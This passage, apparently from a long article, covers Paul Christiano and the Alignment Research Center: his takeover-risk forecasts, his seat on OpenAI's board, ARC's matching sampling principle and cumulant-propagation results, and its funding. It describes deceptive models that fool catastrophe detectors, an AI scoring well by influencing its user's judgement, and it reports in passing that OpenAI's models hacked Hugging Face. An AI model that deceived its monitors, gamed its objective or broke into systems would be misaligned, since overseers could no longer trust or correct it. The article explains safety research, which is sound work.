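so ARC would remove 2% of the risk. In absolute terms, there would be one chance in 250 that its work prevented a takeover that would otherwise have happened.

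It may seem odd that a 10% chance of success produces only a 2% reduction. But success might not eliminate the whole risk, and someone might have succeeded later without ARC's current work. Suppose success would halve the risk, and two-fifths of the 10% chance depends on ARC doing the work now. The reduction is then

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02.

The last two inputs are only illustrative, because Christiano didn't break down his own estimate this way. He did say that success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that starting now made success significantly more likely.

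Whether 2% is worth having depends on what else the same people could do, and Christiano thought few other options came close. He argued that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising as ARC, some of the gambles would pay off and the risk would be much lower. For example, if fifty projects each removed 2% of whatever risk remained, a risk of 20% would fall to about 7%. This argument supports a field that takes many such gambles, but it is less helpful for deciding whether ARC is one of the good ones, because the 2% is Christiano's personal guess, made while he was running ARC and recruiting staff.

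In the comments, a reader objected that no current method has a real chance of scaling to superhuman AI, which would make 20–30% much too low. The disagreement may be partly about what the number covers. Christiano was estimating the chance that existing methods fundamentally break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He thought there was also a very good chance that the methods would work in principle but developers would fail to use them well enough. He put the overall probability of an AI takeover at a similar level, but said this was partly a coincidence, since new methods could still prevent a takeover after existing ones broke down.

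Christiano recommends ARC as a backup, and a backup with a 10% chance of success is worth more if the methods everyone else is working on are bound to fail than if they will probably work. The more pessimistic view would therefore strengthen the case for ARC.

In November 2026, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarised Christiano as thinking that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This can be consistent with a 20–30% chance of a general breakdown. If three approaches each have a 40% chance of working, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If they all fail for the same reasons, it is 60%. Christiano expects the failures to be closely related, so the 20–30% estimate probably depends on his asking only whether the methods last until AI is broadly superhuman,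 not whether they can control whatever comes next.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board. The foundation is a nonprofit that controls the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and owns a large stake in it. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. According to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board, though Axios reported that he was joining that board as well.

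In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI could soon start improving so quickly that people would permanently lose control of it. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every AI developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

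Critics doubted OpenAI's motives. An October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general had given the foundation a year to add a director who wasn't also on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, points out that Christiano's appointment met this requirement only about six weeks before the deadline. It also came soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The site says the timing was more like a "PR move" than good governance, and complains that only two of the foundation's 11 directors are now independent of the company's board.

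OpenAI needed a new director that autumn because of the deadline, but that doesn't explain why the foundation chose someone who was publicly saying that OpenAI was not on track. Christiano may well improve the committee's work, but as one of 11 directors he can't change the structure the critics object to.

The appointment also gave him three roles that could conflict. He advises CAISI, a government body that tests OpenAI's models, so the OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself at CAISI from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusing himself from all evaluations makes sense because the results for a competitor's model could be commercially useful to OpenAI. But it also means he can no longer help with the kind of work the government hired him to do in 2024.

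Christiano gave up his place on Anthropic's trust when he joined the government, but when he joined OpenAI's board, he kept his government post and agreed to recuse himself from certain decisions. A recusal is weaker protection than a resignation because it relies on people to recognise which subjects are off limits, although a recusal from all model evaluations leaves less room for doubt than one from OpenAI's alone.

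The difficulty is smaller at ARC, because ARC doesn't regulate AI companies or judge whether their models are safe to release. It would be greater if the evaluations team had stayed, since Christiano would then lead an organisation that assesses OpenAI while helping to govern OpenAI. But ARC does collaborate with the company on technical work, so anyone who relies on ARC's opinion of OpenAI's methods should know that ARC's director helps oversee them.

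Christiano has remained outspoken about the industry. He appeared as head of ARC on the podcast that Patel published on 16 November and said he was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he argued AI labs should stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. If the labs later slowed down for safety reasons, an adversary could steal that work and race ahead. He thought fixing this would take at least a few months and possibly six to 12.

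Two months after joining the board, a director of OpenAI's nonprofit was publicly calling on OpenAI to suspend some of its most valuable research. This is a fairly good sign that the position hasn't restrained him in public. Constantin notes that the director didn't say where anyone at either company stood on a pause, and he acknowledged that few people shared his view.

### How much time ARC has

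Christiano published several forecasts in the second half of 2026, and some of them leave very little time for ARC's research:

| When he gave it | What he was estimating | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete | About 10% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% |
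| September 2026 | The same within three years | 15% |
| November 2026 | An AI takeover within one year | More like 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence within one year if developers don't slow down | About one in three |

Christiano's September and November estimates of the risk over one year aren't strictly comparable, because he described the outcome a little differently each time. He also said in September that his figures expressed subjective beliefs and didn't come from a model. Still, he seems to have become more worried. According to Constantin, he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, and to METR's findings on the pace of progress at Anthropic.

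Christiano's main concern was that AI would take over AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might have systems that could fully automate this research within 18 months. Christiano was less certain and thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. He believed that once this happened, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models.

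ARC was working to a similar timetable. In the summer Christiano said that if its approach was going to fail, there was a significant chance of finding out within six to 12 months, which would be between early 2027 and that summer. In November he forecast a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by November 2027. If both estimates are right, ARC might have only a few months between learning that its idea works and needing a finished method. The networks in the paper by Wu and colleagues have random weights and haven't learned anything, so that result is still very far from an explanation of a commercial language model.

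The one-in-three figure is conditional on developers not slowing down, and even then there is a two-in-three chance that superintelligence takes longer than a year. Christiano's 10% estimate for ARC already accounted for the possibility that superhuman AI would arrive first. But he gave that estimate before his November warning, and if he now expects superintelligence sooner than he did in the summer, he should probably think ARC is less likely to finish in time.

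Faster AI progress could also speed up ARC's work. Its researchers already use AI extensively, and when Christiano returned he was looking for someone to automate as much of the work as possible. On the podcast he said, in Patel's summary, that the hope was that AI systems would solve alignment themselves during the period of rapid progress. In the summer he had warned against relying on this, partly because people would struggle to take on ambitious projects in a crisis if they hadn't already worked out how to organise them. ARC could therefore be useful without finishing its programme, if it can turn "explain this network" into a problem precise enough that an AI can work on it and people can check the answer.

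## Estimating a network's behaviour without sampling, 2025 to 2026

In ARC's first experiments on neural networks, in 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate the probability of an output that a small language model almost never gives.

ARC calls this problem low probability estimation. It matters for safety because ordinary testing can easily miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a developer who tries a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Ordinary training has the same weakness, since gradient descent can't correct a failure that never occurs during training.

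In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around this problem. It explains why by describing a simple plan for aligning a model. Developers build a catastrophe detector, perhaps a team of AI systems that investigates each output and marks it as catastrophic or not. They then search for the kinds of input that most often lead the model to behave catastrophically, and train it to do so less often.

One difficulty is that a model smarter than the detector could fool it, which ARC hopes to prevent with mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). The other is that developers have to know how often the detector would go off, even when the rate is far too low to measure by testing inputs. ARC's new goal was to estimate that rate from the structure of the model and the detector.

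Suppose the detector goes off only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Seeing one catastrophe by testing inputs directly would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could instead estimate each probability separately, using about a million inputs for each, and multiply the results. That estimate would be very rough, because a million inputs contain on average only one example of each condition. Getting each probability to within about 10% would take some 100 million inputs per condition, but the total would still be billions of times smaller than 10¹⁸. This saving depends on the conditions being independent, which was the assumption Matolcsi had attacked.

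Before 2025, ARC had listed properties that a heuristic estimator should have, but it had no way to decide when an estimator was good enough. Sampling gave it a standard that was tied to something useful and that it could check by experiment or proof. One ARC researcher wrote in 2025 that the theory was progressing faster than at any time since 2022.

### The matching sampling principle

In November 2025 ARC stated its main conjecture, the matching sampling principle (MSP). It concerns a network M with parameters θ, which receives a context *c* and a random input *x*. According to the MSP, there is an estimator G for every type of network, and for every θ there is some advice π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for any error tolerance ε:

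- G takes no longer than running the network 1/ε² times, up to a constant factor;
- G is at least as accurate as averaging 1/ε² random samples;
- G is mechanistic.

The accuracy condition, in symbols, is

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].

The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts, and the right side is the error that sampling would have. Without the context, G would only have to estimate one number, and the advice could simply contain that number. The advice can't contain a separate answer for every possible context, so it has to describe the network's structure.

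"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, the estimator must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network takes *n* bits as input, and a crude argument gives an average output of 0. If the network then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, a sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator without further advice should estimate 100/2ⁿ, which counts the 100 tested inputs and keeps the average of 0 for the rest.

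A deceptive model behaves well on the inputs people check, so ARC wants the estimate to change only when there is a reason for the change. If the network really does output 1 on every input, ARC's no-coincidence principle suggests that a short explanation exists, and the advice given to the estimator should include it.

Winer gives an example in which presuming independence works much better than sampling. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Sampling a million random numbers typically gives an error of about 0.001. A mechanistic estimate can start from the presumption that the scores are +1 half the time and unrelated to one another, which gives an average of zero. Each number checked then changes the estimate by only about a billionth. If the presumption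 is right, the true average is typically around 1/√2³⁰, or 0.00003, so an estimate of zero is about 30 times closer than one from a million samples.

Winer described the lack of correlation as unproven, but said it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The hypothesis was still open when he wrote in June 2026, but a proof found with AI settled it in November. The proof implies that the scores cancel out about as well as the presumption predicts. ARC claims only that when such a presumption fails, some further argument explains the failure, and the estimator can take that argument as advice.

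ARC expects a method like this to always keep up with sampling because it thinks that a gap between an estimate and the true value, if too large to be chance, must have a cause. For example, a simple argument might suggest that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 50% of inputs, when the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples are enough to notice the difference. ARC thinks the cause of such a gap could be of very different kinds.

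Parts of the circuit might share inputs. In the circuit (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃), each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so presuming independence gives 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8 because x₂ appears in both brackets, which the advice can point out. Alternatively, perhaps only ten of the 100 bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The 49% has no further explanation, but advice about which bits matter lets the estimator check all 1,024 combinations.

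If it has time for only 512 of them, it can check those and guess that half of the others give 1. This is only slightly better than sampling, so ARC conjectures only that mechanistic methods can match sampling in general. ARC expects these methods to do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit. The principle's usefulness for safety depends on this expectation, which doesn't follow from the principle itself.

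The basic MSP is also only a claim that good advice exists. ARC has a "train and explain" version in which another algorithm runs alongside the network's training and builds up the advice as it goes, in no more than a constant multiple of the training time. If finding the advice took as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

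### From one neuron to a network

A single neuron is enough to show how calculation can replace sampling. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If the input *x* follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), the average output is

E[max(x, 0)] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

The average of the squared output is 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341 and the standard deviation is about 0.584. With 100 samples, the typical error is 0.584/√100, or about 0.058, which is 15% of the average. Getting the average right to three decimal places would take more than a million samples, while the formula gives it immediately.

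The average output is harder to estimate in the next layer. Suppose a neuron receives the output of one such neuron minus the output of another, independent one, and applies ReLU again. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682. If it were normal, the average output would be √0.682 × 0.399 ≈ 0.329, which is 17% higher than the exact answer of 0.282. The difference isn't normal, because both of the first neurons output zero a quarter of the time.

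Cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution, offer a way to correct this. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how the distribution departs from a normal one. In this example the third cumulant is zero by symmetry. Including the fourth lowers the estimate to about 0.313, which removes roughly a third of the error.

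The normal approximation is also much more accurate in a wide network, where each neuron adds up many inputs. If the second neuron received 256 independent outputs, half of them with a minus sign, treating the total as normal would produce an error of about 0.04%.

Cumulant propagation carries this kind of calculation through a whole network:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. For standard normal inputs, each variance is 1 and everything else is 0.
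2. Multiply by the layer's weights. An exact rule gives the new cumulants.
3. Apply ReLU. The algorithm approximates it with polynomials and uses them to estimate the cumulants of the outputs, up to some maximum order K.
4. Repeat for every layer, then report the mean of the final output.

The algorithm must track covariances because neurons in the same layer share inputs, so they tend to rise and fall together. A higher K gives more accuracy in a wide enough network but requires more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has about 33,000 distinct variances and covariances, but about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants.

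### Results on wide random networks

Wu and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. MLPs are simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The algorithm received the weights of one network and had to estimate that network's average output, which is harder than finding the average over all random networks.

For a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε, where n is the width. The best version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to n/ε², so its advantage grows in proportion to the width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a small enough error, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof to other activation functions, including ReLU.

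They then tried the algorithm on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. To get reliable answers for comparison, they ran about 17 billion samples through the networks. At width 256, with the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times better than sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better for four. For eight, they became worse than sampling once K reached 4.

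The algorithm's main weakness is that its error can grow with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L hidden layers, the squared error is at most some constant times (L/n)ᴷ. With K = 3, doubling the depth could make the squared error eight times as large, whereas sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. The algorithm also often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously tried to optimise it for hardware.

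Researchers have been passing means and variances through networks since at least 1999, and others had already used covariances to train small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues extended the technique to cumulants of any order and analysed its error. Two of their refinements, mainly for handling cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, were essential. Without them, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and sampling did better. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes these refinements to the decision to compete with sampling. ARC had published the basic algorithm in 2022 without finding them, which is some evidence that the new goal was better than the old ones.

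The results on rare events matter most for ARC's purposes. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the neuron's input was greater than 3, so that the average output became the probability of an unusual event. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. With that many samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, around 1 in 570,000. It beat every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

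Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a network. Ordinary training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. What ARC calls mechanistic training uses gradient descent to reduce a calculated estimate of that error instead. They tested it by training a "student" network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random "teacher" 16 neurons wide. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation per step. They suggest that this may be because the student stops being random as soon as training begins, and the algorithm has good guarantees only for random networks.

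ARC is interested in mechanistic training even if it is no faster than ordinary training, because it might produce models that behave differently. Ordinary training teaches a model nothing about a dangerous event that never comes up in the training samples. A calculated estimate could still include the event, so mechanistic training could make the model avoid it.

### Other random problems

ARC has applied the same general approach outside neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) studies averages of a long product of random factors.

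One of these is the number of solutions to a random logic puzzle made of many clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements (or their negations) to be true. A random assignment of truth values satisfies any one clause 7/8 of the time. Presuming that ten clauses are independent gives an estimate that (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%, of assignments satisfy them all. But clauses that mention the same statements aren't independent, and the estimator has to account for this.

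It does so by multiplying in one clause at a time. After each multiplication, it simplifies the result so that the calculation doesn't grow exponentially, while trying to keep the information that will matter most for the remaining clauses. Cumulant propagation also alternates between an exact step and a simplification. The same method works for the permanent of a random matrix, a relative of the determinant that is very hard to compute exactly, and for the share of space that lies on the correct side of many random planes.

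In all these problems the randomness is known in advance and there is no hidden structure, so the estimator needs no advice. This makes the problems tractable, but they don't test the part of the MSP that ARC would need for a trained model.

### A contest that sampling led

ARC opened a contest with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, to find a better method for deep random networks. The contest allowed any method, including sampling, but Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. They encouraged entrants to use language models, partly to find out how much progress AI could make on a problem with a clear score.

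AIcrowd scored each entry by its squared error on random networks, multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, down to a minimum. Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The public scores show how different approaches did:

| Method | Public score in Phase 1, × 10⁻⁷ (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling, for reference | 6.47 |
| skye_nygaard: a fixed set of evenly spread inputs | 1.55 |
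| Team Puffi: evenly spread inputs, corrected with a cumulant calculation | 0.91 |
| Team Puffi: cumulant calculation without sampling | 16.5 |

The first two figures come from skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*. Team Puffi's two figures come from jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey that a participant compiled with help from a language model. The survey also reports that two entries with far better scores disappeared from the public leaderboard after a final rescoring, and that no published technique could explain those scores.

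The leading methods still ran inputs through the network, but they chose inputs that covered the possibilities more evenly than random ones. Many also saved computation by leaving out neurons that almost never fired. Team Puffi's better entry used a cumulant calculation for the first nine layers to correct the sampled result, which cut its error by about 18%. Knowing a network's internals helped mostly by making sampling more efficient.

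Team Puffi's sampling-free entry scored worse than plain sampling but better than ARC's published method. It stored the fourth-order cumulants in a very compressed form and cut the final error by 77% compared with ARC's algorithm at K = 3.

AIcrowd acknowledged in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. This reduced the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. If Wu and colleagues are right about how the error grows, their bound for K = 3 would fall by a factor of 8³, or 512. Phase 2 offered $100,000 in prizes, in addition to the $50,000 for Phase 1. Submissions closed on 17 October, and the organisers were expected to announce the winners on 15 November.

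The MSP is the claim that a good mechanistic method exists, and Phase 1 doesn't disprove it, because such a method could exist without anyone having found it. ARC also knew that its algorithm broke down on deep networks. But outsiders with strong AI tools and a financial incentive spent weeks on random networks, the easiest kind for ARC's approach, and their best methods relied on the sampling ARC wants to replace.

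### Small trained networks

Trained networks are much harder, even when they are tiny. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC studied one family in most detail, which has to find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
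|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not fully |

ARC defines understanding a model as being able to estimate its accuracy from its weights. A convincing account of what the neurons do isn't enough. One test is whether the estimate is as good as one obtained by sampling with the same amount of computation. A stricter test, surprise accounting, measures in bits how surprising the model's success remains after the explanation, then adds the surprise of any facts the explanation relies on. ARC considers a model fully understood if this total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the model.

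For the 10-parameter model, ARC divided all possible inputs into six regions, and in each region the model's decision follows a simple linear formula. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights used 14 bits. In four regions, ARC then had to check only which of two coefficients was larger, which used another 4 bits. In the other two, the coefficients had to agree to about one part in 2¹¹, which added 22 bits. The total was 40 bits, plausibly about as much selection as training had applied. The analysis also predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate, and took only a handful of operations.

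The number of regions grows exponentially as models get deeper, so checking each one separately becomes impractical. For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

The 432-parameter model has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC worked out approximately what five of them do. One tracks the largest number seen before the most recent one. Others calculate the largest number when one position is left out. ARC used this idea to build its own model by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the trained model's other neurons are more densely connected, and the small errors in the approximations add up. ARC couldn't turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the model's accuracy, and said that matching sampling on this model would be a major research breakthrough.

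Modern language models have billions of parameters, far more than the models in AlgZoo, which suggests that ARC still has a long way to go. However, the AlgZoo analysis relied heavily on people looking for patterns, and ARC hopes to replace this manual work with an algorithm.

### The plan for a powerful model

Winer set out in June 2026 how all this might one day align a powerful AI:

1. Watch the model's training and detect each new piece of structure as it appears in the weights.
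2. Turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the model will receive, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to make that estimate acceptably small.

ARC compares this to a mathematical proof by induction. A random network is the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be to update the estimator after each step of training, so that it stays accurate as the network learns.

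Nobody knows how to do the inductive step. Cumulant propagation assumes that higher-order cumulants are mostly small enough to ignore, but training can make particular ones important, and the advice would have to identify them. In 2025 ARC worked out what the advice should contain for a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer of weights is trained, but it had not yet found a fast enough way to use that advice.

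The leading idea is that advice could be a kind of compression. If a network has structure, it should have a description shorter than a list of its weights. Winer's example is AlphaZero, an AI that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers it used are enough to reproduce the network, but only by repeating the training, so the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run. Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and says continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

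ARC's results also don't cover real data. They are for inputs with a known distribution, such as standard normal numbers, and nobody can write down the distribution of questions that people will ask a chatbot. Winer proposes learning about the inputs from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown centre, one can estimate the centre from samples and then calculate the model's average output. This can be more accurate than running every sample through the model.

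He thinks it is safe to trust samples of the world but not samples of a model's behaviour, because training has shaped the model, unlike nature, to look good to people and possibly to fool them. This distinction is sensible for ordinary data but less reassuring if another person or AI system is choosing inputs to cause a failure. ARC has spent very little time on this part of the plan, although Winer thinks it has recently become a set of well-defined technical questions.

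The last gap is the training objective. The pipeline needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes, and no short list of rules captures what people value. Winer favours an AI that keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgement. The function would also have to prevent the AI from scoring well by influencing that judgement, a more general form of the problem of the diamond and the cameras. He calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and doesn't expect ARC to be able to test solutions for years.

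### The counterexample of December 2026

While Winer was describing these gaps, his colleagues were working on a different weakness of the MSP, the undefined word "mechanistic". They hoped to replace the word with a condition a computer could check.

The condition concerned how quickly an estimator improves. With sampling, the squared error after *t* samples is proportional to 1/*t*. Adding up the errors for every value of *t* gives

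1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

which grows very slowly (the first million terms come to about 14.4) but has no limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its total, the "cumulative squared error", is finite. The improvement needed is only about a logarithmic factor. If this had been true, ARC could have told AI systems to search for any estimator with a finite total, in the hope that it would turn out to be mechanistic.

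ARC found estimators that met the condition for several problems, including the random logic puzzles. After about six months, it was ready to publish a paper on the conjecture. Then, while ARC was collaborating with OpenAI, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. Two people at OpenAI helped, including Gabriel Wu, who had previously worked with ARC on rare outputs.

The counterexample uses a long chain of random lookup tables. Each input determines a starting point, the tables map that point from layer to layer, and the output is +1 or −1 depending on the endpoint. Hilton and colleagues verified the disproof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and concluded that it reveals a fundamental obstacle, not just a loophole in the wording.

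The counterexample disproves only a version of the conjecture in which an estimator's efficiency is measured by how many times it looks up a random value. The main conjecture concerns computing time, and disproving it may require an extra assumption that certain problems are hard to compute. Hilton and colleagues consider the main conjecture very likely false. The estimators they found for particular problems still work, and the counterexample doesn't affect the MSP, which requires only that a mechanistic method do as well as sampling.

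Another flaw of the finite total as a substitute for "mechanistic" was that methods using evenly spread inputs, like those that did well in the contest, often meet the condition too, even though they still draw conclusions about unseen inputs from the ones they try. ARC sometimes gives the condition to AI systems as a useful target but no longer treats it as a priority.

The work took ARC's researchers and visitors about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues called this a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the start. They thought they should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a precisely stated problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, so that it will have better questions to give stronger AI systems.

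Hilton and colleagues say the result makes them only slightly less confident in the MSP and in ARC's agenda. That is logically reasonable, since a method can match sampling without beating it. But the conjecture that failed was precise enough for an AI to refute, while the MSP still depends on a word that ARC can't define. That the MSP hasn't been refuted is therefore weak evidence that it is true.

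## Money, staff and published output

ARC has only five full-time researchers, so a person-year is a lot of work for it. Lack of money doesn't seem to have kept it so small, at least up to the end of 2024. By then it had raised $20.2 million and spent $16.9 million, almost two-thirds of it on evaluations.

US charities have to publish a yearly tax return, Form 990, that shows their income, spending and highest salaries. Siviq and Intellispect, two websites that republish these forms, cover ARC's first four years between them. The figures are in thousands of dollars:

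| Year | Income | Total spending | Theory | Evaluations | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (from March) | 476 | 153 | 109 | 0 | 322 |
| 2022 | 4,466 | 1,425 | No separate figure | No separate figure | 3,363 |
| 2023 | 10,044 | 6,272 | 938 | 4,164 | 7,135 |
| 2024 | 5,219 | 9,054 | 1,881 | 6,640 | 3,300 |

The rest of the spending went on management and fundraising. Intellispect describes ARC's 2022 projects but doesn't give the cost of each. ARC spent about $262,000 that year on grants, probably mostly prizes from the ELK contest. It also held a week-long retreat for the winners.

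The table leaves out donated services and facilities, which were worth about $709,000 in 2023 and $455,000 in 2024.

### Theory was the cheaper half

In 2023 ARC spent more than four times as much on evaluations as on theory. The evaluations team needed engineers, contractors and computing, while the theory team's costs were mostly salaries. ARC also reported $13,050 in lobbying expenses that year, because a staff member had advised on the drafting of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and talked to a few federal legislators.

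Most of ARC's evaluations spending in 2024 was a transfer of $4.48 million in cash and about $77,000 in other assets to METR, a new organisation. Without this transfer, ARC would have had a surplus of about $719,000 that year instead of a deficit. According to the tax form, METR didn't complete its separation until May 2024, so some of ARC's income for that year may also have been meant for evaluations.

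ARC's spending on theory doubled between 2023 and 2024, to $1.9 million. Its five highest-paid theorists earned a total of about $1.1 million in 2024, equal to more than half of that year's theory spending.

Christiano worked full-time without pay from 2021 to 2023, so the earlier figures understate what the research would normally have cost. If ARC had paid him what it paid Jacob Hilton in 2023, about $299,000, its spending on theory that year would have been almost a third higher.

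ARC had $3.3 million left at the end of 2024. It had spent about $2.4 million on theory, management and fundraising that year, so without new income the reserve would have lasted about 16 months. ARC was still recruiting in the summer of 2026, which suggests it had raised more money by then. Siviq has no accounts for 2025 or 2026, so the amount and the donors are unclear.

### Who gave the money

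The public versions of the tax forms leave out donors' names. Some of the donors have published their grants, and other databases fill in part of the rest:

| Funder | Amount | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | About $2.18 million | AI safety | Probably 2022 |
| Founders Pledge | $1,846,000 | The ARC Evals team | Not given |
| Effective Ventures Foundation USA | $1,500,000 | General support | Not given |
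| Open Philanthropy | $1,250,000 | General support over two years | November 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy | $265,000 | General support | March 2022 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $72,000 | AI safety | Probably 2022 |

The figures for the Long-Term Future Fund and for Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, are the least certain. They come from Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*, which summarises a donations database called OpenBook. Tallinn makes many of his gifts on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but the summary doesn't link his money to a particular funding round.

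Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center* gives the amounts for Founders Pledge and Effective Ventures and mentions four more grants without naming them. It also lists $1.25 million from Good Ventures, which funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants. This is almost certainly the November 2022 grant, so the table includes it only once. The Long-Term Future Fund was part of Effective Ventures, so those two rows may overlap slightly.

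These grants total about $7.1 million, roughly a third of what ARC received by the end of 2024. Only the Founders Pledge grant, for evaluations, is clearly marked for a particular team. Donors may have restricted others, since ARC held $1,146,000 in restricted funds at the end of 2023 and none a year later. The records give a full split between theory and evaluations for ARC's spending, but not for its income.

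Open Philanthropy granted the Alignment Research Center $265,000 in March 2022 and another $1,250,000 in November, for a total of $1,515,000. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* dates the second grant, which was meant to last two years. Secondary sources differ on the 2022 figure because some count only the March grant. EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, for example, gives a total of just over $260,000 as of July, before the second grant.

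In late 2025, the grants database of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, listed only two grants to ARC. Together they come to less than 8% of what ARC had raised by the end of 2024, although Open Philanthropy is sometimes taken for ARC's main backer. Both grants came while Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, was on ARC's board. This possible conflict of interest ended when he left the board in April 2023.

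Small donors have hardly affected ARC's finances. An online fundraiser for the evaluations team, *Donate to METR (formerly ARC Evaluations)*, raised $20,544 from 20 supporters. On a separate page, *Donate to the ARC Theory project*, ARC says it expects to spend the gifts on theory, but it can legally spend them on anything unless someone giving more than $10,000 arranges a restriction.

### The FTX grant

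In 2022 the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave ARC $1.25 million. FTX went bankrupt that November, and many of its customers couldn't get their money back.

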